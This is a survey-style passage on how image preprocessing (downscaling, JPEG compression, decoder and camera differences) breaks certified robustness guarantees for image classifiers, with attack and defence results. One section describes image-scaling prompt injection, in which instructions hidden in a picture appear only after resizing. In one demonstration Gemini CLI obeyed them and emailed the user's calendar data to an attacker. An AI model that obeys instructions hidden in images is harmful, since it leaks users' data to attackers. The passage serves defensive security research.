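The problem is easy to solve because downscaling is linear. Apart from rounding, scale(X) = L × X × R, where the matrices L and R depend only on the method and the image sizes. An attacker can recover L without seeing the library's code by shrinking an image that is white along its diagonal and black elsewhere, then dividing the result by 255. The problem then splits into many small quadratic programs, first one for each column and then one for each row.

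In their test on local software, Xiao and colleagues hid a wolf in a 672-by-224-pixel picture of a sheep, which the program shrank to 224 by 224. The attack worked against the default scaling methods of all three machine-learning frameworks they tried (Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch).

Xiao and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-recognition services, which do not disclose their input size or scaling method. They tested the 600 plausible combinations of size, library and method in a few minutes, using 150 probe images that each covered four combinations. They then hid the same picture of a sheep in each of 935 photographs, none of which showed sheep or similar animals. The services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent ranked sheep or goat first for every image. Microsoft Azure's service tagged more than 60% of the images "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

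These results show that the services received the hidden picture, but they don't show whether people would overlook it. Quiring and colleagues tested both. They paired 600 photographs with random target images from other classes, at scaling ratios from 2 to 10, and asked 36 people what they saw in a sample of the resulting images. The classifier VGG19 recognized the target in nearly every downscaled image, whichever library did the scaling. At ratios above 5, participants overlooked most of the attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow. When the attack targeted Pillow's wider bilinear and bicubic kernels, they always noticed the hidden picture.

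The attacker can often choose the ratio, because the system accepts files of different sizes. If the height and width of the source double, the share of its pixels that a fixed kernel uses falls to a quarter of what it was. The choice of pictures limits the attack more. Xiao and colleagues point out that hiding a dark picture in a white one leaves visible dark dots. They also point out that cropping or filtering before the resize can spoil an attack unless the attacker knows about it and compensates.

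### What happens to the certificate

Let s be an ordinary photograph of a sheep, and suppose the network has a certificate around its tensor P(s). Let s′ be the same photograph with a hidden wolf. The certificate remains true because it covers only tensors within ε of P(s), and P(s′) is far outside that ball. If the two resized pictures differ by 90 grey levels in root mean square, their ℓ2 distance is about 137 for a 224 by 224 colour image, while the largest ImageNet benchmark radius discussed above is 1.5.

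Computing a new certificate for each incoming image does not prevent this attack. The tensor P(s′) shows a clear wolf, so the certifier may well certify the answer "wolf", and that certificate would also be true. Quiring and colleagues note that the attack would work even against a network without adversarial examples, because downscaling can produce a perfect image of the target class.

The certificate still protects against an attacker who can make only small changes to each pixel value. In nearest-neighbour, fixed-width bilinear and area scaling, the weights are never negative and add up to 1, so if no source value changes by more than ε, no value in the small image does either, apart from rounding. Bicubic kernels have some negative weights and can enlarge the change somewhat. Image-scaling attacks fall outside this limit because they change a few pixels by a large amount, even though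 the source image still looks similar.

### Hiding a small perturbation

Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, used the same weakness to hide an ordinary adversarial perturbation instead of a whole picture. Their attacker sends images to the system and sees only the predicted label. Attacks of this type add random noise to an image and use the resulting labels to estimate a direction that leads across the decision boundary. Gao and colleagues generate the noise at the network's resolution, then compute noise for the large image that shrinks to approximately the same pattern. The search therefore concentrates on changes that survive the resize.

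They tested the method on ImageNet photographs of 672 by 672 pixels, which OpenCV's bilinear method shrank to 224 by 224 for a ResNet-50. To compare perturbations at the two resolutions, they divided the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation in the large image by 3, the scaling ratio. This is equivalent to comparing root-mean-square changes, because the large image has nine times as many values. The results below are for HopSkipJump, one of the two attacks they adapted.

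| Setting | Median perturbation after 10,000 queries | Median after 20,000 queries | Success within a length of 1.0 after 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone, 224×224 | 1.78 | 0.94 | 53% |
| Whole system, ordinary noise | 1.42 | 0.82 | 60% |
| Whole system, noise fitted to the resize | 0.45 | 0.28 | 90% |
| The same, with a median filter as defence | 1.24 | 0.68 | 67% |

The size of the gain depends on the resizing ratio. OpenCV aligns the centres of the two images, so at a ratio of exactly 3, bilinear resizing uses only the centre pixel of each 3×3 block. The attacker needs to change only those pixels. The perturbation keeps its ℓ2 length, but the image has nine times as many values, so the scaled length falls to a third. At a ratio of 5 it should fall to a fifth. A second experiment, on photographs of faces, came very close to both predictions. After 20,000 queries, the median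 perturbation was 3.58 for the network alone, 1.17 at a ratio of 3 and 0.70 at a ratio of 5.

Unlike the hidden wolf, this attack is constrained by the certified radius, because its perturbation must still exceed that radius after the image is shrunk. Resizing lets the attacker achieve this with a less visible change, and at a ratio of 3 the root-mean-square change is a third as large. Gao and colleagues add that the benefit appears in the ℓ2 norm but not in ℓ∞, which is consistent with the argument above about non-negative weights.

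They repeated the attack on Tencent's commercial service with 100 photographs, using 3,000 queries per photograph at a cost of $1.18 each. With perturbations of scaled length at most 2.0, the attack adapted to the resizing step succeeded on 51.7% of the photographs, compared with 21.8% for the ordinary attack.

The attack also exposed a weakness in earlier defences. Quiring and colleagues had proposed a filter that replaces each pixel the scaler is about to use with the median of its neighbours. It stopped every ordinary image-scaling attack they tried and restored the original prediction for at least 99.6% of the attacked images. An attacker must rewrite about half the pixels in the window to change the median by a lot, which people notice. But a small perturbation only has to move the median slightly, so the attacker can adjust just the few pixels whose values lie between the old median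 and the new one.

Three detectors also failed, including one that shrinks the image, enlarges it again and compares the result with the original. The distortions it measured for attacked and ordinary photographs were indistinguishable. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* presents newer methods that reliably detect attacks that replace the whole scaled image, even when the attacker knows about the detector. They also perform well when only a small part of the image changes. But a good measured detection rate does not prove that every accepted file produces a tensor inside the certified ball.

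Of the five defences that Gao and colleagues tested, only random filtering remained effective. It replaces each pixel the scaler uses with a randomly chosen neighbour. Averaged over the random choices, the result is the same as weighting all the pixels in the window equally, so an attacker gains no more by changing one pixel than another. The filter also reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. In Quiring and colleagues' tests, the classifier's prediction stayed the same after random filtering for 89% to 98% of unmodified photographs, depending on the scaling method, compared with about 99% for the median filter.

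### Demonstrations on production systems

In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), Trail of Bits, a security company, applied the attack to multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. The hidden content was a written instruction that became legible only after the system shrank the picture. In one demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, configured to let connected tools act without the user's approval. The assistant then emailed data from the user's calendar to the attacker. Trail of Bits also reports successful attacks on several other products, including Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark. Vertex AI Studio's interface displayed the full-size picture, so the user could not see what the model received.

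Trail of Bits gives no success rates, and none of these products came with a robustness certificate. The demonstrations therefore show only that the resizing step was still exploitable in widely used products six years after Xiao and colleagues' paper. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) report success rates of 87% to 91% for an attack that adapts to the model's replies, but they tested one model with only 20 images. The abstract of a Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), raises the same concern about audio transformations and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

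Trail of Bits recommends that systems limit the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking large images, and show users a preview of the model's actual input whenever they transform an image. Under the first recommendation, a classifier with a fixed input size would have to reject images of any other size. Xiao and colleagues consider this practical for sensors with a fixed format but not for internet services, whose users upload pictures of all sizes.

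### Does averaging remove the problem?

The simplest defense against all these attacks is a better scaling method. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) concludes that anti-aliasing reduces performance by only a couple of percent and completely eliminates the threat, though it limits this claim to the attack as formulated in the paper.

There is strong evidence that area scaling protects against an attacker who wants to hide a whole picture. Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks against it, one that spreads the change over every pixel in a block and one that turns as few pixels as possible black or white. Both gave the network the target picture every time, but they largely overwrote the source. The first attack's average distortion corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 95 grey levels. The second usually had to change around half of all pixels, and never fewer than 28%.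 Even when the attacker could pick the most suitable source for each target, parts of the target were visible in every image.

These results make sense because the average of the changes in a block can never exceed their root mean square. The small image's root-mean-square change is therefore at most that of the source image, so an attacker who wants a very different tensor must make a large change to the source image. The fixed-width bilinear kernel does not impose this limit, as Gao and colleagues' threefold and fivefold gains show.

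Averaging removes the extra advantage that a sparse kernel gives an attacker, but it does not protect the network from ordinary adversarial examples. An attacker who has a perturbation that changes the network's answer at 224 by 224 pixels can repeat each of its values across the corresponding 4 by 4 block of an 896 by 896 picture. The block averages then change by exactly the intended amounts, and the root-mean-square change is the same at both sizes.

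Averaging also discards detail that people can see. A block with eight pixels at level 78 and eight at level 178 has the same average as a block of uniform grey at level 128. Fine lettering drawn in those two levels may be legible in the full-size file but absent from the tensor. Two images that look different can then have identical tensors, and one certificate covers both. Quiring and colleagues warn that the blur can remove structure needed to recognize an object. According to Gao and colleagues, changing the scaling method of a finished system can also lower its accuracy or require retraining, which is one reason operators prefer add-on defences.

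Averaging also preserves coarse patterns of light and dark, which can contain a message that a model does not detect at full size. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, used an image generator to embed written instructions in textured scenes such as foliage and woven fabric. They counted a success when a model did not report the words at 512 by 512 pixels but did after the picture was shrunk to 64 by 64. Across four commercial models, 58.75% of 300 images met this test. The rate fell to 17.68% at 128 by 128 pixels and 6.85% at 224 by 224, the usual input size of the ImageNet classifiers above.

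In a separate test on 100 images, adding area resampling as a defence reduced the attack's success rate only from 68% to 67%. Unlike in the earlier attacks, the generator creates the whole picture, so there is no original photograph that it must resemble, and success depends on a model's output at full size, not on whether a person could find the words there. Zhao and colleagues got better results with a detector that compares the text a model finds at several sizes and rejects the image if words appear only in the small versions. It reduced the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, but required ten model runs per image.

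## What do JPEG compression and differing image software do to a certificate?

JPEG compression can make a change of one grey level in one pixel about a hundred times as large, because it rounds the strengths of wave patterns instead of pixel values, and in much larger steps. Shrinking a picture by averaging, by contrast, keeps small changes small. Image libraries also decode, resize and convert colours in slightly different ways, so one file can produce several different input tensors even without an attacker.

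### From pixels to coefficients and back

A JPEG encoder begins by converting each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values. The eye resolves colour less finely than brightness, so the encoder usually keeps only one pair of colour values for every square of four pixels (chroma subsampling). It then divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values, subtracts 128 from every value and applies the discrete cosine transform,

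F = D b Dᵀ,

where b is the block and D is a fixed 8 by 8 matrix of cosines. The result F holds 64 coefficients, each of which gives the strength of one wave pattern, from a uniform shade to a fine chequerboard. This step loses nothing. It also preserves ℓ2 distance, so the coefficients of two blocks are exactly as far apart as the blocks themselves.

The encoder next divides each coefficient by the matching entry of a quantization table and rounds the result to a whole number, which causes the main loss. The decoder multiplies that number by the same entry, inverts the transform, adds 128, enlarges the colour channels, converts the result to red, green and blue, and rounds to 8-bit values. A quality setting from 1 to 100 scales the table. At quality 50, the usual table for brightness has entries from 10 to 121, and most of the large ones apply to fine patterns, which are the high frequencies.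 *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue et al., 2018) explains that JPEG achieves most of its compression through this quantization, by suppressing the high frequencies that contribute least to human perception. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam et al., 2026) found that at quality 50, 56.5% of the energy in the high-frequency coefficients survived, compared with at least 95% in the low-frequency ones.

The effect of JPEG compression on a certificate depends on who runs the encoder. If a system only decodes the files it receives, an attacker can choose the coefficients directly, or avoid the coarse rounding by saving at quality 100 or in a lossless format. Decoding is then a linear calculation followed by ordinary pixel rounding. But many services recompress every upload, and Fardin and colleagues note that all the major social-media platforms do. The coarse rounding then happens after the attacker's change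 and before the image reaches the network.

### A one-level change that moves a block by 99

Suppose a system compresses greyscale images at quality 50. One 8 by 8 block holds a faint chequerboard whose pixels alternate between 7 levels above and 7 below a mid-grey of 128, except that the middle 16 pixels alternate between 8 above and 8 below. JPEG divides the coefficient for the finest pattern, 49.26, by its step in the quantization table, 99, and rounds the result, 0.498, to 0. All the other coefficients also round to 0, so the decoder returns a uniform grey block.

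Now an attacker raises one bright pixel at the centre from 136 to 137. This pixel has a weight of 0.24 in the coefficient, so the coefficient rises to 49.504. Dividing by 99 gives just over one half, which rounds to 1, so the decoder draws the finest pattern at a strength of 99. The four central pixels each change by about 24 grey levels. Because the transform preserves length, the whole decoded block moves by about 99 levels in ℓ2 distance, or 99/255 = 0.39 on the scale from 0 to 1. The attacker's change to the input was 1/255, or 0.004.

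Neither an ℓ2 certificate with a radius of 36/255 (0.14) around the grey block nor an ℓ∞ certificate with a radius of 2/255 covers the new block, although pixel rounding barely weakens the latter. If the system accepts real-valued signals, an arbitrarily small change can cause the same jump, so the codec has no finite Lipschitz constant. Restricting the input to 8-bit images makes the constant finite, but this example shows that it is at least 99.

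The triangle inequality doesn't help much either. Rounding can change the difference between two coefficients by at most one quantization step, so the ℓ2 distance between two decoded images can exceed the distance between their sources by at most the ℓ2 norm of all the quantization steps. At quality 50, that norm is about 537 grey levels for one block. For the 784 blocks of a 224 by 224 greyscale image, it is 59 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is far larger than the radius of any certificate in use. The corresponding figure for pixel rounding is 0.88.

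Ordinary photographs fare much better than this worst case. Most of their high-frequency coefficients are close to zero and far from a rounding threshold, so rounding usually removes a small change. Researchers hoped to use this as a defence.

### Compression as a defence

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, attacked OverFeat, an early image classifier, with the fast gradient sign method and saved the attacked ImageNet photographs as JPEGs at quality 75. Before the attack, the class that the network ranked first had an average probability of about 0.6. Changing each pixel value by one grey level reduced this to below 0.15, and compression raised it to just over 0.4. The network classified one attacked photograph of an agama lizard as a rock crab with a probability of 0.93, and as an agama with a probability of 0.96 after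 compression. When the attack changed every value by 5 or 10 levels, compression had almost no effect.

To test whether any disturbance of the same size would also help, they randomly shuffled the changes that compression had made among the pixels and added them to the attacked images. The average probability fell further, so the benefit came from the structure of the compression.

They wrote that they did not yet understand why compression reverses small perturbations. The sizes of the rounding steps may partly explain it. Because the transform preserves length, a perturbation of one level per pixel changes the coefficients by one in root mean square. The brightness table at quality 75 has steps from about 5 to 61, so rounding removes most of these changes. A perturbation of ten levels per pixel changes the coefficients by ten in root mean square, so many more of them round to a different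 value.

SHIELD turned the idea into a full defence. It compresses each 8 by 8 block at a quality chosen at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80, then takes a majority vote among networks retrained on compressed images. Das and colleagues reported that it stopped up to 94% of attacks by an adversary without access to the model and up to 98% by one who knew the network but not the defence. They argued that rounding would also hinder a better-informed attacker, because it leaves gradient methods without a usable gradient. Rounding is a step function, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

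### Attacking through the codec

An attacker can get around the zero derivative by putting a smooth approximation of JPEG in front of the network and optimizing through both. Shin and Song did this in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (2017). By including several compression levels at once, they produced images that fooled a JPEG-defended model up to 691 times as often as the baseline attack did.

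Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used an even simpler substitute. Their attack runs the real codec to compute the network's output, but computes the gradient as if the codec left the image unchanged. This works because a compressed image looks much like the original. They used it against JPEG and, combined with other techniques, against a family of input transformations that had seemed to protect ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy under the strongest of those defences fell from over 60% to 0%. *GraCIAS* (2020) applied the same substitution to JPEG alone, with changes of up to 16 grey levels. Accuracy was 0% for three of the four networks tested and 9.82% for the fourth, Inception v3.

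SHIELD's developers helped re-examine it in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019). The attack used Shin and Song's approximation and averaged the scores over all four qualities and all four networks, which removed most of the benefit of the random choice. It could change pixels by up to 16 grey levels. SHIELD classified 17 of 1,000 attacked photographs correctly and assigned 643 to the class that the ensemble had originally ranked least likely.

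The same defence did much better against less informed attackers. When the attack ignored compression and used a network outside the ensemble, accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 38.1%, and no photograph was classified as the attacker's chosen class. When the attacker knew the defence but had to train substitute networks, accuracy fell to 21.4%, but still no photograph was classified as the chosen class.

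A crop that nobody had intended as a defence contributed significantly to the robustness reported in the original SHIELD paper. Besides compressing each image, the published evaluation code cropped it to its centre, a step normally switched off for testing, and the attacks had not allowed for this. Cornelius noticed when images that fooled one implementation of SHIELD failed against another, and further experiments showed the crop's effect.

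Compression can still spoil attacks that don't account for it. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) observes this for attacks made without access to the model. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) states that an image built to survive quality 50 will fail at quality 75. This can be avoided by using several levels together, as Shin and Song did. Fardin and colleagues used a similar method in 2026 to make protective changes to people's photographs survive uploading, but they tested only four images.

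These figures measure how often particular attacks failed, so none is a certificate. SHIELD's apparent protection largely disappeared within a year. Certifying the network behind the codec would not have provided a guarantee for the original image, because the certified ball surrounds the compressed image and the attacker changes the image before compression.

### What an attacker gains by knowing the pipeline

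The attacks on SHIELD used the networks' internal gradients. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) studied an attacker who sees only the predicted label, as in Gao and colleagues' attack on resizing. If preprocessing maps several of the attacker's trial images to the same tensor, the attacker wastes those queries.

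The improved attack applies the known preprocessing to each trial image before submitting it. Applying most common steps twice has the same effect as applying them once, so the attacker knows which tensor the network will receive. The attack estimates a useful direction from these tensors, maps it back to the source image through a smooth version of the preprocessing, and then searches for the smallest source change that produces the desired tensor.

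The table gives the average ℓ2 change, measured on the source image, that HopSkipJump needed to make a ResNet-18 misclassify ImageNet photographs.

| Preprocessing | Attack that ignores it | Attack that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | not applicable |
| Crop from 256×256 to 224×224 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Nearest-neighbour resize from 1024×1024 to 224×224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
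| JPEG at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

With JPEG, an attacker who ignored the codec needed a change more than twice as large as without JPEG, but an attacker who accounted for it needed one less than half as large. The jumps described above are probably one reason for the second result, because a small change to the source can grow as it passes through the codec. Compression may also make the network less certain about ordinary photographs. The neural compressor still made the attack harder after the attacker adapted to it, but a better attack might need a smaller change than the 15.8 this one needed.

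The attacker can learn the pipeline with few queries. Sitawarin and colleagues first find two images that differ by one grey level in one pixel but receive different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Almost any disturbance of such a pair changes at least one label. They then guess a preprocessing step and alter both images in a way that this step would undo. The labels stay the same if the guess is right, but one soon changes if it is wrong. On models hosted publicly by Hugging Face, they identified a JPEG quality between 50 and 100 in an average of 70 queries and a typical resizing step in about 49. Keeping the preprocessing secret is therefore weak protection against anyone who can submit a few hundred images.

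### The same file in different software

A network's answer can also change without an attacker. In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) compared a network's internal features for photographs and for their copies at JPEG quality 50. For some photographs, the two sets of features were about as far apart as those of two dissimilar pictures. They also found two neighbouring video frames that look the same to the eye but for which the network's "fox" scores were 27% and 63%.

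Decoding the same JPEG file with different libraries causes smaller differences. In theory the inverse cosine transform has one correct result, but *SysNoise* (2023) reports that some libraries use a faster, less accurate version and that implementations also differ in details such as the cosine function. Colour conversion adds more variation. Many hardware decoders produce a video format that separates brightness from colour, which the program must then convert to red, green and blue. For a grey pixel with a stored brightness of 86, the usual formula gives level 82, while a common whole-number approximation gives 81.

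*SysNoise* trained networks on ImageNet with one set of image software and tested them with others. It used four decoders and eleven resizing methods. For colour, it converted the images to the video format and back.

| Network | Original accuracy | Average loss from another decoder | Average loss from another resizing method (worst case) | Loss from colour conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet, for microcontrollers | 63.40% | 0.41 points | 4.02 (9.31) | 0.20 |
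| MobileNetV2, half width | 64.94% | 1.98 | 2.04 (3.14) | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39% | 0.98 | 0.75 (1.69) | 0.09 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.43% | 0.29 | 0.45 (0.93) | 0.17 |
| Swin-Base, a transformer | 83.54% | 0.11 | 0.21 (1.27) | 0.97 |

These are net losses, so they understate how many answers changed. A loss of 0.98 points means at least 490 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images went from right to wrong, and more did if others went from wrong to right.

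Switching image libraries between training and testing can lower a model's accuracy, though some switches have almost no effect. A ResNet-50 trained on images decoded with Pillow scored 76.43% with Pillow and almost exactly the same with OpenCV, but 75.31% with FFmpeg. Resizing methods with the same name also differ between libraries. Accuracy fell from 76.57% to 75.35% when a model trained with Pillow's bilinear method was tested with OpenCV's, probably because Pillow uses a wider kernel.

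Choosing software at random during training nearly removed the accuracy loss from decoding, and accuracy stayed between 76.41% and 76.53% with all three decoders. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small attacks, made the losses from decoding and resizing worse in one comparison. In another, it reduced the variation between settings but lowered ordinary accuracy by 19.2 points.

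### Do these differences fit inside a certified radius?

Accuracy alone can't show whether a certificate still applies, because a tensor may leave the certified ball without changing the model's answer. On a 224 by 224 colour image, the outputs of two decoders can easily differ by more than an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. As with the slightly brightened picture earlier, a difference of a hundredth of a grey level before rounding can be enough. An ℓ2 radius of 1 or an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 leaves far more room for small differences.

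The effect of converting a grey picture to the video format and back can be calculated exactly. The format in *SysNoise*'s formulas has 220 brightness values for 256 grey levels, so 36 levels change by one step. If all grey levels are equally common in a 224 by 224 picture, 14% of its values change and the ℓ2 distance is about 0.57. That distance is four times an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, but the change is within an ℓ2 radius of 1 and an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. Coloured edges can change by more, because the format also stores colour at a lower resolution.

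Differences in resizing can be far larger. Suppose a program shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, and the picture contains a white vertical line, one pixel wide, on black. If the line falls beside the centre of the kernel, OpenCV's bilinear method gives it a weight of 0.5 and produces a grey of about 128, while Pillow's wider kernel gives it a weight of 0.22 and produces about 56. The difference of 72 levels far exceeds an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Along a line 224 output pixels long, the ℓ2 distance is about 7.3, almost five times the largest ImageNet benchmark radius mentioned earlier.

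An operator who certifies each tensor as it arrives avoids this problem, because the certificate then applies to the tensor the network receives. The mismatch matters when someone computes certificates in advance with one library and the product runs another. The certified ball around a test photograph may then not contain the deployed tensor, and the share of test images certified in the laboratory need not hold for the product. The simplest remedy is to use the same library, version and settings for both certification and deployment.

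### Cameras

A camera's processing is harder to hold constant, because it often differs between camera models and adapts to the scene. The sensor records only one colour at each point, so the camera estimates the other two. It then corrects the white balance, reduces noise, brightens dark areas, sharpens edges and usually compresses the result. Several of these steps are nonlinear. For example, with a tone curve that raises brightness to the power 1/2.2, a change of 0.001 in the recorded light becomes about 1.4 grey levels in a dark area (brightness 0.01), but only 0.17 of a level at half brightness. Automatic exposure and white balance also depend on the whole scene, so a bright object in one corner can alter every pixel.

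Some attacks survive all these changes. Dziugaite and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone, and a large fraction of the photographed images still fooled the network.

Whether an attack through one camera also works through another depends on how closely the attacker fitted it to the first. Evidence from face recognition suggests a trade-off, although the systems there varied in the software that finds and crops the face. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) varied the image transformations while building its attacks. The resulting images transferred better to systems with other face detectors but were slightly weaker against a system whose preprocessing matched the attacker's.

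## How can preprocessing be brought inside the certificate?

A certificate for the network tensor also protects the source image if the preprocessing map P never enlarges a change by more than a known factor. When P has no such limit, as with JPEG compression, the proof has to cover P too. Verifiers can treat preprocessing as part of the network or bound the set of images that a transformation can produce. Randomized smoothing can instead add its noise to the source image, so that P becomes part of the classifier being smoothed.

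### Converting a radius

Suppose that P has Lipschitz constant K, so that any two source images s and s′ satisfy

‖P(s′) − P(s)‖ ≤ K × ‖s′ − s‖.

Suppose preprocessing P maps a source image s to the model's input tensor and has Lipschitz constant K. If s′ lies within ε/K of s, then P(s′) lies within ε of P(s), inside the certified ball. A certificate with radius ε on the tensor is therefore also a certificate with radius ε/K on the source image. K depends on the norm, so the same resize operation can have different constants for ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

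When a resize averages each 2 by 2 block of pixels, changing the four pixels by a, b, c and d changes the output by (a + b + c + d)/4. The square of that is at most (a² + b² + c² + d²)/4. Adding up all the blocks gives an ℓ2 constant of 1/2, so a radius of 1 on the tensor becomes a radius of 2 on the source. The source has four times as many values, so the certified root-mean-square change is the same at both sizes. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies pixels and has a constant of 1, so the radius stays at 1 while the number of values quadruples, which halves the certified root-mean-square change.

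For the ℓ∞ distance, K is the largest sum of absolute weights for any output pixel. A common fixed-width bicubic kernel, centred midway between two pixels, gives four neighbours in a row the weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. Their absolute values add up to 1.25, and applying the kernel in both directions gives 1.25² = 1.5625. A tensor radius of 8 grey levels then covers 8/1.5625 = 5.12 levels on the source, so 5 whole levels. This still holds after rounding to 8 bits, because a difference of 5 levels grows to at most 7.81 and rounding can raise that to no more than 8. OpenCV's bicubic kernel has larger negative weights, which bring the sum to 1.89, so the same tensor radius covers only 4 levels.

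| Step | ℓ∞ constant | ℓ2 constant |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 1 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour shrinking | 1 | 1 |
| Averaging 2×2 blocks | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bicubic shrinking by 2, fixed width | 1.56 | 0.78 |
| Bilinear enlargement by 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Normalization with a smallest deviation of 0.224 | 4.46 | 4.46 |

The product of the constants of successive steps is a valid constant for the whole sequence. Normalization has a large constant because it divides by a number well below 1, and this makes published radii easy to misread. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.03 equals 7.65 grey levels if pixels are on a scale from 0 to 1. If the radius is in normalized units and the channel's standard deviation is 0.225, it equals only 0.03 × 0.225 × 255 = 1.72 levels, and an attacker limited to 8-bit values can exceed it by changing one pixel value by two levels. For an ℓ2 radius, the safe conversion multiplies by the smallest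 of the three channels' standard deviations, so 0.5 in normalized units guarantees only 0.112 on the pixel scale.

### Preprocessing as the network's first layers

The conversion rule can be very pessimistic when the change that P enlarges most is not the one to which the network is most sensitive. When Pillow's anti-aliased bilinear method shrinks a picture by a factor of 2, its ℓ2 constant is 1/2, reached when the whole picture brightens evenly. Suppose that the network's margin responds most strongly to a chequerboard pattern on the tensor. The resize's overlapping windows largely cancel such a pattern. If the margin is linear and the tensor radius is 0.1, the attacker needs a source change of length 0.8 to reach the decision boundary, but the conversion rule guarantees only 0.2.

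A verifier can recover this difference if it receives the resize and the network together. Resizing, cropping and normalization each multiply the input by a matrix and add a constant, which verifiers already handle as an ordinary network layer. The user places these layers in front of the network and defines the norm ball on the source image.

*REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) uses this construction for a cloud service. The service runs an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features, and each client trains a small classifier on those features. The client first certifies its own classifier, which gives a radius in feature space. The server then uses CROWN, a bound-propagation method, to search for the largest change to the image that provably keeps the features within that radius. If the client's image has the wrong size, the server writes bilinear resizing as a matrix W,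 adds W as a layer before the encoder and runs the same search. The resulting radius applies to the client's original image.

They tested this on resized CIFAR-10 photographs with an encoder for 32 by 32 images. The table compares the average certified ℓ2 radius with the value the conversion rule would give from the radius at 32 by 32, assuming that the resize aligns the centres of the two images.

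| Source size | Radius with the resize as a layer | Radius by the conversion rule |
|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 0.082 | 0.069 |
| 32×32 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| 64×64 | 0.303 | 0.276 |

The layer makes the radii 10% to 19% larger. The comparison is rough, because resizing the test photographs also changed their content. The calculation took the server about one second per image and required two queries from the client, while smoothing the encoder and classifier together took more than 70 seconds of server time and required 100,000 queries. However, the faster method needs a specially trained encoder. With ordinary self-supervised training, the average radius at 32 by 32 was 0.012 instead of 0.138.

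Some changes to the source have no effect on the tensor. Changing pixels outside a central crop is an obvious example. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, found less obvious ones in the resizing step of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Widely used resizing programs store their filter weights as whole numbers, so the calculation before rounding multiplies by an exact integer matrix. They reconstructed this matrix for 28 combinations of filter and ratio, and 27 of the reconstructions matched the library's output bit for bit. They then looked for whole-number patterns that the matrix turns into zero.

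For bicubic shrinking by a factor of 2, the smallest pattern that the resize removes completely changes four neighbouring columns by 1, −3, 3 and −1. Multiplied by 40, it changes pixels by up to 120 grey levels, which is easily visible at full size but still leaves the small picture unchanged. Over 100 rows of one colour channel, the multiplied pattern has an ℓ2 length of about 7. A tensor certificate with radius 1 converts to a source radius of only about 2, so the converted certificate does not cover the pattern, even though the pattern cannot affect the network's output. A verifier that includes the resize as its first layer can take this into account.

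The same result means that a certificate can hold even when the model's answer is wrong. Cakiroglu and colleagues built pairs of images for which the same question has different correct answers, such as one picture with three marks and another with two. All 45 pairs produced identical tensors, while none of 147 control attempts did. A certificate for such a pair would correctly prove that the model gives both pictures the same answer, but that answer would be wrong for at least one of them. The construction does not work at every ratio. Of 20 bicubic configurations, 17 allowed it, and all 17 shrank the picture by a whole-number ratio.

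The layers must also follow the program's sequence of steps. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) compared classifier predictions after a direct resize and after a chain of resizes to the same final size, and found that the resizing path affects the predictions. A system that shrinks an upload once for storage and again for the network therefore needs two resizing layers.

### Clipping, rounding and codecs

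Clipping is easy to include. Bicubic kernels with negative weights can produce values below 0 or above 1, which programs usually replace with 0 or 1 before normalization. Clipping never increases the distance between two values, so its constant is 1. A verifier can also represent it exactly as

clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1),

where ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Nearly all verifiers support this function because so many networks use it.

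Rounding to 8 bits has no finite Lipschitz constant, but its error is never more than half a grey level. A verifier can therefore replace the rounded value with z + e, where z is the value before rounding and e is an unknown between −1/510 and 1/510, and prove the result for every possible e. This is sound because the true rounding error always lies within this range. It is also pessimistic because the true error depends on z, while the verifier lets each e vary freely. For a 224 by 224 colour image, these extra unknowns alone can move the tensor by an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.76. In effect, the network must be certifiably robust to a change of half a grey level in every tensor value before the attacker changes anything.

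For an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit, the whole-number argument given earlier for rounding is often tighter than letting each rounding error vary freely. If the resize has a constant of 1 and the attacker can change each source value by 2 grey levels, the rounded tensor also changes by at most 2 levels. With free rounding errors, the verifier would have to search 2.5 levels on either side of the unrounded value. A mixed-integer solver could represent rounding exactly with one integer variable per tensor value, but a 224 by 224 colour image would need 150,528 of them.

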